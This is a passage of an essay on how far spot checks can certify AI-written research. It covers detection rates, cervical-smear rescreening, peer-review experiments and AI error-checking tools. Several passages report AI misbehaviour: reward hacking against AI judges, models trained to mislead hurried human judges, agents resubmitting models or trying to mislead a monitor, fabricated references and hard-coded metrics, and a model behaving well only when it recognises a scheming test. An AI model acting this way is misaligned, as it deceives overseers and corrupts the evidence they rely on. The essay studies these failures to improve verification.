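These differences are modest, and some of them depend on how people set up the agents. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that changing the model or the persona in the prompt shifted the agents' conclusions. A laboratory that varied both might get more varied conclusions than one that ran a single default setup a thousand times.

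Studies of errors show a larger difference, though the comparison is not entirely fair. On three sets of questions, Kohli's nine AI judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8. But the majority of the human annotators decided which answers were right, so any reading that most people shared counted as correct, and any different reading that the models shared counted as a common error.

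In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran an experiment similar to Knight and Leveson's with AI coding agents. Given the same specification, the agents wrote 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same test case in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different agents and in all three languages had this mistake.

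The AI programs failed together 3.7 times as often as independence predicts, compared with about ten times for the students' programs, but this does not show that the agents were more independent. The students all wrote in Pascal, and the 13 AI programs in Pascal failed together on 419 cases, where independence would predict about three. The ratio also depends heavily on how often each program fails by itself, so neither comparison shows which group was more independent. Voting still reduced failures. Groups of three AI programs failed an average of 131 times in a million cases, against 387 for single programs.

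None of these studies measured how often AI-written papers share a false conclusion with each other, or how often human-written papers do. A direct test would give many AI systems and many human teams the same research questions, with answers known only to the organisers, and compare how often two AI systems make the same mistake with how often two human teams do. The comparison would also need to account for how widely each system is used. Even if two runs of one model were no more alike than two human teams, a flaw in a model that wrote a third of a field's papers could affect all of those papers, and few human teams have ever had that much influence.

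## Errors unlike those humans make

The signer drew her 60 claims at random, so a claim with a kind of error nobody had seen before was as likely to enter her sample as one with a misplaced decimal point. But most people who check research, such as referees and supervisors, usually take a judgement sample. They check the places where errors seem likely, and they have learned where those places are from human work.

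Suppose 100 of the 2,000 claims are false, and a reviewer picks out 400 that look risky and checks 60 of them. If 60 of the false claims are among the 400, she will find about nine errors. If how risky a claim looks is unrelated to whether it is false, she will find about three, as a random sample would. If the false claims mostly look safe, so that only four are among the 400, she will find none more than half the time, whereas a random sample of 60 from all 2,000 would find none only about 4 per cent of the time.

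### The cues that reviewers use

Mathematicians call the impression they form of a proof before checking any step its "smell". Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, explain that judging proofs this way has worked fairly well because people with poor mathematical intuition usually leave enough superficial faults to arouse suspicion. Referees rely on it more as papers grow past a hundred pages and line-by-line checking becomes rare. AI-written mathematics can look flawless and still contain a basic mistake, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. The strongest models probably make fewer mistakes that crude now than when Klowden and Tao wrote in March 2026, but a reader still can't infer from a proof's flawless appearance that its steps are sound.

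Polished prose may also be a less reliable sign of quality in AI-generated research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. More complex writing, measured by sentence length and syllables per word, went with a better chance of publication after peer review among papers with no sign of AI assistance, but a worse chance among papers with such signs. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Publication is a rough proxy for quality, and people wrote most of these papers with some help from older models, so the result may not carry over exactly to AI-generated research.

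Polish can still be informative. When Miyai and colleagues gave coding agents short summaries to write from, the newer Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4 for presentation (3.83 against 3.49) but made slightly more serious errors. With longer summaries, it did better on both. A reviewer who saw only the finished papers could not have told which case applied.

Reviewers also use one error to judge where others are likely. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out that people tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, in clusters, and more often when tired. Someone who gets a calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. They argue that language models' mistakes are spread across topics, and that the models are as confident when wrong as when right.

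AI errors have patterns, but a reviewer can't assume they are the ones she knows from human authors' work. Fabrications are heavily concentrated in particular papers, according to the FabScore study by Chen and colleagues, and Kosmos was much less accurate when interpreting results than when analysing data.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a case that shows how accuracy in one part of an AI model's work can be a poor guide to the rest. In September 2026, the author was preparing the paper with help from the AI model Claude Fable 5. The model presented accurate tables from the results files but also made three unsupported claims about the paper, including a wrong account of what one script was for. The author noticed that the model's description of the experiment was inconsistent and went back to the source documents. A reviewer who found the tables perfect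 and concluded that the model was careful would probably have accepted the three claims as well.

### Unfamiliar, hidden and difficult errors

An unfamiliar error is one that reviewers don't expect, because people doing the same work seldom make it. It may be very easy to see once someone thinks to look for it. A hidden error leaves no trace in the material the reviewer has. A difficult error is visible in that material and of a known kind, but finding it takes skill or time.

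*The AI Research Assistant* (2026) gives a good example of an error that is difficult to find. An AI helping with a mathematical problem assumed that a function's second derivative never changes sign, then derived a bound that holds only if the derivative is constant. The author found the mistake only by checking the argument in detail. A student could easily have made the same mistake, and a reviewer could find it in an afternoon.

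Access to the logs and code might expose a hidden error, but more time would not. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), AI auditors looked for four kinds of fault in AI-run research and detected all four significantly better with the logs and code than with the paper alone. To catch an unfamiliar error, a reviewer mainly needs to know that it exists. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an account of working with Anthropic's models in early 2026, reports that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating unless the instructions said what type of cheating to look for.

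An invented reference is perhaps the clearest example of an error that people seldom make. It may name two real authors in the right field, a real journal and a title they could well have chosen. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes models making up even the DOI, the permanent identifier that should lead to the article. People often get a year or a page number wrong, but they rarely cite a paper that doesn't exist, so referees check whether a reference is relevant and assume it exists. The Lancet audit found thousands of invented references in published papers, though a one-minute search would expose one.

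A hard-coded metric is harder to classify, because dishonest researchers also invent numbers but seldom publish the program that invents them. In the FabScore paper with the made-up success rate, anyone who reads only the polished results can't see the fault. A reviewer who has the code can also miss it, because the standard test of a published result is to rerun the program and compare, and this program will keep giving about the same figure. She has to read how the script arrives at the number.

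Bowkis and colleagues imagine a subtler case, in which an AI agent builds a test of whether a model is scheming and names the file scheming_test.py. If the model can see the file name, it may behave well only because it knows it is being tested. The paper's conclusion would then be unsupported, even if every number in the paper were accurate.

Bowkis and colleagues think a human researcher would be unlikely to do this. That is debatable, since naming a file after its contents is ordinary good practice, which is also why a reviewer could overlook the name. They add that models can recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so the same kind of leak could occur through channels no reviewer would think to check.

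### Whether AI mistakes really surprise reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that AI agents have a fundamentally different cognitive architecture from people and so behave differently on the same task. The agents' errors are therefore likely to differ too, and reviewers may struggle to spot even those that would be easy to correct. The paper supports this with examples but does not measure it.

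There is evidence that AI work differs from human work. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) classed 371 AI proofs as taking a different path from the human text. Experts reviewed 29 proofs flagged as errors and confirmed 26. The other three were correct, but an AI judge had compared them with a longer human proof and objected to a missing case that the statement never required. Expecting work to look human can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed errors. But unusual correct proofs are weak evidence of whether reviewers overlook unusual mistakes.

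Some AI mistakes look human. A student might well make the same circle mistake as the coding agents that Ron and colleagues tested. Schneier and Sanders also mention that models respond to small changes in wording, as people do in opinion polls, and recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle.

A direct test would give reviewers human and AI errors of similar difficulty, with the same access to code and data, and compare how many of each they missed. None of the studies described here did this. A low detection rate for AI errors alone would not show that they are harder to catch, because experts miss ordinary errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

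### What training for approval leaves behind

Bowkis and colleagues' second argument is that training these systems tends to leave the errors reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers reward outputs that human judges approve of. On tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, judges will approve some wrong answers, and training does nothing to discourage those answers.

Suppose a system makes 80 errors of one kind and 20 of another in a batch, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 8 of the first kind and 18 of the second will remain.

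| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 26 |
| Errors reviewers catch | 74 | 9 |
| Errors reviewers miss | 26 | 17 |

Reviewers see an eightfold improvement in the system, but the number of errors they miss has fallen by only a third. A signer who judged the system by what reviewers found would be far too optimistic.

Worse, training could also teach the system to make wrong answers look right, so that reviewers might miss more errors. The evidence for this is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on human feedback made models more convincing to hurried human judges without making them more correct. A later critique in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training had cut the source stories so short that most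 questions were unanswerable. When the critics fixed that and other problems in one setting, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the effect disappeared, though they did not repeat the human study. The original team replies in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that real judges often can't read the whole source either.

The closest recent measurement comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a model to answer medical and science questions, rewarding it whenever an AI judge ticked an item on a checklist. At intervals they measured the share of newly ticked items that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak judge, that share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between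 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise.

So training can make approval and correctness diverge, but how far depends on the judge. Even with a better judge, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), judges who compared whole answers without a checklist still preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent of prompts. The same review describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in AI judges. Models learned to exploit six of them during training but never discovered the other two, so a flaw in a judge doesn't always cause problems.

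There is less evidence from human judges. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trained a model to write grant abstracts that a judge could not tell from real ones. The rate at which its abstracts fooled biomedical experts rose from 44 to 55 per cent. The later abstracts included purported preliminary findings, which make a proposal sound well grounded. But the fooling rate measures resemblance to real abstracts, not how many errors the experts missed.

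Instructions may not be enough to counter the pressure. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for persuading led it to use prohibited tactics, including fabrication. Prompts and clean examples helped at first, but the model soon reverted, even when the rules appeared in its reasoning. Redwood Research reports a similar problem in everyday use, where outputs' apparent quality was improving faster than their actual quality. This is one group's experience with difficult tasks, and its post estimates about a 70 per cent chance that the problem will shrink greatly within a year.

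### Learning the new patterns

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items and found the same three failures throughout training, in both subjects and with both judges. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, credited something the answer never stated, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the exact claim required. These failures became more frequent with training, but their kinds didn't change, so a reviewer could put all three on a checklist.

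Software can help too. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) identifies papers with AI-fabricated tables by finding mismatches between a table's text and its numbers, without the code. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), an AI judge preferred model-written sections of papers to those by human experts in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, but new marking criteria developed from expert writing reversed the preference. Mathematicians have adapted to new methods before. Klowden and Tao recall that early computer-assisted proofs were controversial until authors began publishing reusable code and separating the computation from the rest of the argument.

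Error checklists are hard to keep current. A checklist drawn from one system may not suit its successor. If developers train on reviewers' improved feedback, the listed errors will become rare while others remain, so a clean result against an old checklist will mean less each year.

Another reply, and a fair one, is that the problem is not wholly new, because human fraud is also meant to deceive and science has survived it. But fraud takes effort and puts a career at risk, so reviewers can reasonably assume that most authors believe what they write. Training for approval affects all of an AI system's work and requires no intention to deceive. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), says he is less motivated to read a paper properly when its source believed only that the text was "plausible". Investigators do have one advantage with AI, which is that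 they can run the same system again on a thousand test problems. A person suspected of fraud would not agree to that.

### Research with measurable results

The most encouraging evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten faults in AI models that researchers already had tests for, including deception, flattery of users and invented facts. Teams of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train these faults out of small open models.

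Each agent read earlier work, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code against the rules. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests whose questions the agent never saw. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities failed. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

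For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another test that the agents did not know about. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents trained against only one test, the gains did not generalise, as expected from the argument about training for approval.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AI because the people had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

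A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer, and one agent planned to defend a banned technique as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. But the monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots, and the true rate could be higher.

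The warning from Bowkis and colleagues was part of the reason Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these problems, in which fixed tests rather than human opinion decided whether a method worked. They caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to judge. The tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, the gains might not survive further training, and the methods could have harmed abilities that nobody measured.

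A signer can check some claims without guessing how an AI system goes wrong. If a paper reports that a training method makes a model less deceptive on a particular test, she can have someone repeat the training and retest the model, preferably on a new test as well as the original. But if a paper concludes that the next model is not scheming, she has no such measurement to repeat and must judge the argument.

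## Whether the signer would recognise the error

The signer's 60 checks may have come back clean because the claims were right, or because she missed the errors in false ones. The formula for a clean sample leaves out the second possibility. To include it, she needs to know her detection rate, *d*.

### Adding the detection rate to the formula

A check turns up an error only if the claim is false, which has probability *p*, and the signer recognises that it is false, which has probability *d*. If she raises no false alarms, the chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is

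(1 − *pd*)^*n*

This is the earlier formula with *pd* in place of *p*. A clean sample therefore limits *pd* to about 3/*n*, and the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate itself is about

3/(*nd*)

If the signer recognises 27 per cent of the errors she meets, her 60 clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 18 per cent. As many as 360 of her 2,000 claims could be false, so her attestation of "below 5 per cent" would be unjustified. Professional checkers in a large medical trial did no better than 27 per cent.

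| Detection rate | Upper limit on the error rate after 60 clean checks | Clean checks needed for "below 5 per cent" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 59 |
| 80% | 6.1% | 74 |
| 50% | 9.7% | 119 |
| 27% | 18% | 221 |
| 10% | 49% | 598 |
| 5% | 97% | 1,197 |

The last column shows that she can make up for a low detection rate with more checks if she knows the rate, but more checks don't help with a kind of error she never recognises. Suppose 60 of her claims are false because the system copied a number wrongly, and she catches 90 per cent of those she checks. Another 60 are false because the system left out a failed experiment, and nothing she reads reveals the omission. If she checked all 2,000 claims, she would find about 54 errors of the first kind and none of the second. After correcting the 54, she would still be signing for 66 false claims, even if she found no errors on a second reading.

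### How American laboratories check cervical smears

Cervical screening shows what can happen when people rely on a second look without knowing how good it is. In a Pap test, a laboratory screener examines cells from the cervix under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. Most slides are normal, so a screener can pass hundreds without seeing anything serious.

Press coverage of poor laboratory work in the 1980s helped bring about a federal law in 1988 and detailed rules under it. The current rules, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), require each laboratory to review at least 10 per cent of the cases its screeners read as negative. The laboratory must choose these cases at random from its caseload, include some patients at higher risk, and finish the review before reporting the results. The rules also limit each screener to 100 slides a day, which over eight hours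 leaves just under five minutes per slide.

Laboratories can use the second reading to estimate how many abnormal slides they miss. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, explained the method in 1997. CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* defines the false-negative rate as

FN/(FN + TP)

TP is the number of abnormal slides that the first screening found, and FN is the number it missed. In the CDC's example, a laboratory screens 1,000 slides and finds 20 abnormal ones. Someone then rescreens the other 980 and finds five more. The false-negative rate, FN/(FN + TP), is 5/(5 + 20), or 20 per cent. A rate above 20 per cent may call for an investigation, according to the CDC, and 5 per cent is about the best that manual screening can achieve.

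The calculation assumes that the second screener finds every abnormal slide. If she recognises only 27 per cent of them, the five she found imply there were about 18.5, and the actual false-negative rate is 18.5/(18.5 + 20), or 48 per cent. A second screener who found nothing would give the laboratory a measured false-negative rate of zero, so the laboratory scores better when rescreening is careless.

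Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, measured how often rescreening misses abnormal slides, using results from a clinical trial of AutoPap, a machine that reads slides. The trial covered 25,124 slides. Routine rescreening by people found 11 cases and missed 73 per cent of the abnormal slides, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening. AutoPap rescreening found 80 cases and missed 34 per cent.

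The counts exaggerate AutoPap's advantage, because it probably had about three times as many abnormal slides to find. If people found 11 cases and missed 73 per cent, there were about 41 for them to find, and the same calculation gives about 121 for AutoPap. The miss rates are a fairer comparison, and they still strongly favour AutoPap. Routine rescreening lowered the laboratories' overall false-negative rate by less than 1 per cent, which is very little for a procedure the government requires.

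### Why the laboratories thought they missed so little

Most laboratories using rescreening reported catching well over 95 per cent of abnormal slides. In large blinded studies, the figure was consistently around 80 per cent, according to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009).

Poor rescreening can account for most of this gap. For example, a laboratory might receive 1,000 abnormal slides, find 800 and miss 200. If rescreening catches 27 per cent of the 200, it finds 54. The laboratory then calculates a false-negative rate of 54/854, or 6 per cent, and reports that its first screening catches 94 per cent of abnormal slides, when it catches 80 per cent.

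Nobody noticed because the rescreening included no known positives. A first screener had already called every slide negative, and no one knew which were abnormal. When a second screener found nothing, the laboratory could not tell whether the slides were all normal or the screener had missed an abnormal one. Similarly, if the signer finds no errors in her 60 claims, she cannot tell whether the claims are all correct or she has missed an error.

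A laboratory can get some known positives without any extra slides by doing a quick check before the full examination. At McGill University's hospital laboratory, a screener looked at each slide for 45 to 90 seconds, then a different person examined it fully without knowing the first verdict. The full examination found most of the abnormal slides, and the laboratory could see what share of these the quick look had caught. Renshaw and his colleagues used that share to correct for what the quick look had missed. Over 51,792 smears, they estimated that full screening caught 85 per cent of abnormal slides in the first eight months and 88 per cent in the next eight. Individual screeners ranged from 64 to 100 per cent.

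The correction works only if the two screeners tend to miss different slides. Pathologists did not review slides that both had passed, so the correction would also have missed an abnormality that was hard for everyone to detect.

High agreement between two readings can also mislead. In 1993, a Rhode Island hospital had almost 30,000 slides read again after federal inspectors found serious deficiencies at its laboratory. The review found that the laboratory had been right in 99.4 per cent of cases, and the CDC cites this as evidence that complete rescreening is rarely productive. But if about 3 per cent of the slides were abnormal, as at McGill, a laboratory could miss a fifth of the abnormal ones and still be right 99.4 per cent of the time.

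In Pap screening, the CDC distinguishes laboratory errors, where someone overlooks abnormal cells on the slide, from sampling errors, where the abnormal cells never reached the slide. A reader who sees only normal cells can't tell whether the patient is healthy or the sample missed the lesion. *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology* (McCrory, Matchar and colleagues, 1999) concluded from the few less biased studies that Pap screening detected only 51 per cent of abnormalities, far fewer than people generally believed. Similarly, someone reading research can't detect errors that leave no trace in the text.

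The 27 per cent figure doesn't transfer directly to research. A screener makes a visual judgement in a few minutes, while the signer can spend a quarter of an hour comparing a number with its source. She may catch nearly every copying error and still judge poorly whether an experiment supports a conclusion. The smear case still shows that a whole profession can overestimate its detection rate for years while following the rules.

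### Errors planted in manuscripts

Medical journals have tested reviewers more directly, by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers find. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a journal had accepted, introduced eight areas of weakness, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight.

In the same experiment, reviewers who had to sign their reports found no more errors than those who stayed anonymous, and hiding the authors' names made no difference either. This is a small reason to doubt that signing makes a checker more careful, although a reviewer who signs a report takes on much less responsibility than someone who vouches for the research itself.

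Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three test papers to 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, 2008). Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29 and 33 per cent.

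Some of the reviewers received training between papers, either in person or from a self-taught package, but the training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

Reviewers caught about 30 per cent of the errors on average, but they caught some kinds quite often and others hardly ever. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how the study assigned patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this flaw, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were worse at spotting problems with the context of a study.

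These experiments probably understate how many errors a careful signer could find. A referee who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the other seven, and nobody asked the reviewers to trace claims to the data. But the experiments are a fair guide to what a signer would find from an ordinary reading of each paper, which many will be tempted to rely on.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

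The detection rate can also fall as errors become rarer. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew wide attention to the problem in 2005 with laboratory experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It reports that making targets rare can raise the miss rate from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent in many kinds of task. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

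The main cause is that people who expect few targets require more evidence before reporting one, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object stays about the same. They may also stop looking sooner.

Detection rates can fall sharply when targets are extremely rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92 per cent of targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If a checker's detection rate fell in the same way, the upper limit on the error rate that 60 clean checks could support would rise from about 5 per cent to 18 per cent.

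If the signer measured her detection rate on a poor AI system and then moved to a better one, the old rate could be too high. The better system would make fewer errors, but she would be less likely to notice the ones that remained.

This effect may be weaker in research. Comparing a reported number with a results file follows definite steps, and the signer is less likely to stop halfway through than someone scanning a picture. Feedback also seems to influence the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which both novices and experts identifying diseased blood cells became more reluctant to report rare targets when told after each answer whether they were right, but not when they received no feedback. A signer usually gets no such feedback. But a long run of claims that match their sources could give her the same impression that errors are rare. None of the experiments described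 here tested people checking research claims.

Looking again at the same material helps less than one might expect. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which people saw the same displays twice. They missed the same target both times in 12.8 per cent of cases, compared with the 6.8 per cent predicted by chance. The regular smears that the CDC advises partly avoid this problem, because each test uses new cells. The CDC calculates that a laboratory with a 25 per cent false-negative rate would miss a lesion three years running only 1.6 per cent of the time if the misses were independent. A signer who rereads claim 1,412 has the same claim and evidence as before, so she can't expect a similar gain.

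### How well experts check AI-written research

The closest recent evidence on human checkers comes from the reviews of the FARS papers. Tang and colleagues gave experienced reviewers the code, experiment logs and raw output for each paper, and required them to check the paper against this material. The reviewers raised 47 flags for integrity problems across 39 of the 140 papers.

These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody had an independent list of the real problems. But the reviewers' disagreements suggest that some missed problems others caught. The papers had two reviews each on average, so if every reviewer had caught every problem, the 39 affected papers would have received nearly 80 flags instead of 47.

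A rough calculation gives a detection rate of about 27 per cent and suggests that about 61 per cent of the papers had an integrity problem, more than twice the share that anyone flagged. It assumes that every affected paper was equally easy to spot, that the reviewers worked independently and that they raised no false alarms. The match with the smear trial is a coincidence, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it depends on only eight repeat flags. Any false alarms would also make the reviewers look worse than they were. Still, the reviewers had relevant expertise, the code and the logs, and they often failed to report problems that another reviewer of the same paper reported.

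*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) indicates how much access to such materials helps. In a test by Luo and colleagues, auditors correctly told flawed AI research from sound work 53.7 per cent of the time from the manuscript alone, barely better than guessing, and 81.5 per cent of the time with records of how the system had worked. A signer would gain much more from asking for these records than from reading twice as many manuscripts without them.

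None of the studies described here planted known errors in AI-written papers and measured how many of those errors human experts found. This is a serious gap because the signer's formula needs a value for *d*.

### How well AI systems find errors

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), an early test of AI checkers, introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of these errors. Only about one in 16 of the errors it reported matched a known one, and models rarely found the same errors when run again.

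Newer systems do far better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on 29 mathematical errors from SPOT. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 per cent of the errors, while the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) found 89.7 per cent, or 26 of the 29. PAT divides a paper into sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones, and has separate AI agents examine each section before another agent combines their reports.

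These scores are not directly comparable with the original 21.1 per cent, which covered every kind of error in SPOT, including duplicated images. The original test also required a closer match in wording for an error to count as found. With only 29 errors, the 95 per cent interval for PAT's detection rate runs from about 74 to 96 per cent. The corrections and retractions were public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

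Three tests from 2026 with planted errors give a more modest figure.

- *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30.
- The same paper reports that a University of Chicago group used the same approach in eight subject areas, and that its best setup found 71.6 per cent.
- *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. The strongest system, Skepthical, found about 70 per cent of those in astrophysics.

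At a detection rate of 70 per cent, 60 clean checks would support an error rate "below 7 per cent", close to the signer's original claim. But she has to choose her tool carefully, because two freely available models built for reviewing machine-learning papers found fewer than 3 per cent of the errors planted in papers from that field. If a checker with a 2.3 per cent detection rate examined 60 false claims, it would still report no errors a quarter of the time.

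A checker that finds 70 per cent of errors on average can also miss some errors every time. In the psychology test, pooling all the systems' reports raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93 out of 100. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where the paper left out something it should have contained.

The planted errors may not resemble real ones, as the psychology paper acknowledges. It adds that its results should ideally be weighted by how common each kind of error is in practice. Nobody had checked all 100 planted errors by hand. A signer whose AI system mostly makes errors of omission would catch a much smaller share of them than the tests suggest, even with the best tool.

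False alarms are a separate problem. When Google offered PAT to authors at two computer-science conferences, over 90 per cent found it mostly or very helpful, but only 56 per cent of respondents at one and 65 per cent at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Someone has to sort the real errors from the false alarms. If that person is tired or in a hurry, she may dismiss a real error, and the whole process will then catch fewer errors than the tool found.

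### Arguments no person can follow

In the cases so far, a signer with enough skill, time and access could have recognised the error. An AI system might also produce an argument that no person can evaluate, because it is too long or depends on ideas nobody has learned.

Length alone has kept reviewers from fully checking a proof before. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, that relied on extensive computer calculations. After several years, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to verify the entire proof by computer.

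If each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, the conclusion holds whether or not anyone understands why the proof works, so a signer can rely on a computer to check the steps. An argument from experiments can't be checked this way, because even if each result is correct, a reader still has to judge whether the results together support the conclusion.

Suppose an AI agent argues that the next model is not scheming, using a theory of AI behaviour that no human researcher can follow. The signer can confirm that every number matches the logs, but she can't tell whether the theory is wrong. Her detection rate for that error is therefore zero, and her sample puts no limit on how common it could be. A simpler explanation from the agent might help, but she would then be judging the explanation, which could be sound and persuasive even if it left out a flaw in the full argument.

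The signer could test the theory's predictions. If it correctly predicts how several new models will behave, she has some reason to trust it without following the reasoning, much as people trust weather forecasts. But that evidence covers only conditions similar to the tests. It would be weakest for claims about the behaviour of models more capable than any yet tested, which may be the claims people most want signed.

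If no such test is available, she could attest only that the numbers match the records and state that she could not evaluate the argument.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

A defender of spot-checking could say this is too pessimistic, because checking work is often much easier than producing it. A proof may take months to discover but only a few days to read. An experiment can take weeks, but someone can compare its reported result with the output file in minutes.

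The reply is right about many individual claims, as one of PAT's successes shows. The main theorem of a paper on Banach spaces, an area of abstract mathematics, depended on a false claim. The model accepted the claim when given a single request, but PAT constructed a counterexample. Finding the counterexample was hard, but checking one can be fairly easy, so PAT left a smaller task that a person could do.

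When the tool finds no counterexample, the signer has no similar evidence to check, and she can't tell whether the theorem is true or the tool failed. She can trust a reported error on the strength of the evidence supplied with it, but to judge how far to trust a report of no errors, she needs to know the tool's detection rate. Research-level proofs are still difficult for such tools. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a set of mathematics papers containing errors that their authors later corrected, and calls the set very challenging for current checkers, although its own method found more errors with fewer false alarms.

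Checking research can also be easier in principle than producing it but take longer in practice, because the signer now has to keep up with a machine rather than another person. FARS spent about two and a half hours and $1,120 on each paper. A human reviewer could easily take longer than that to examine one paper's code, logs and claims properly. Jayaram and colleagues note that line-by-line checking of a dense proof can take days, and that referees at a leading theory conference rarely check proofs in full.

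Empirical claims can be even harder to check. To confirm that a treatment works, the signer may need to repeat the experiment, which takes as long as the original. If she checks only that the paper agrees with the data, which is easier, her attestation should describe only that check.

### Relying on a competent team

The signer doesn't have to recognise every error herself. An audit partner signs for work that junior colleagues did, and no single scientist understands every method in a large collaboration. The signer can reasonably rely on a statistician for the statistics and a biologist for the biology. The *d* in her formula is then the team's detection rate, which may be much higher than her own.

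Three checkers who each catch 27 per cent of errors will together catch 61 per cent if their misses are independent. The gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same errors, so it is better to choose people who are good at finding different things. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly. This may be partly because they notice different things, but it may also mean that some of them are unreliable.

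But a team's competence is hard to judge from the outside. The smear laboratories employed trained staff under federal supervision, and most still believed they caught over 95 per cent of abnormal slides. The FARS reviewers rated their own confidence at an average of 3.8 out of 5. The signer cannot work out from her colleagues' qualifications or confidence what share of errors they would find, so she would need to test them on errors she already knows about.

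A team can have a good average detection rate even if one member misses many errors. The McGill laboratory as a whole caught 85 to 88 per cent of abnormal slides, but one screener caught only 64 per cent. If the signer's team divides 60 claims equally among six people and one of them misses most errors, a clean result on any of that person's ten claims is little evidence that the claim is correct. The signer should record who checked each claim, so that she knows which results to check again if a colleague proves unreliable.

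## Better samples and measured checkers

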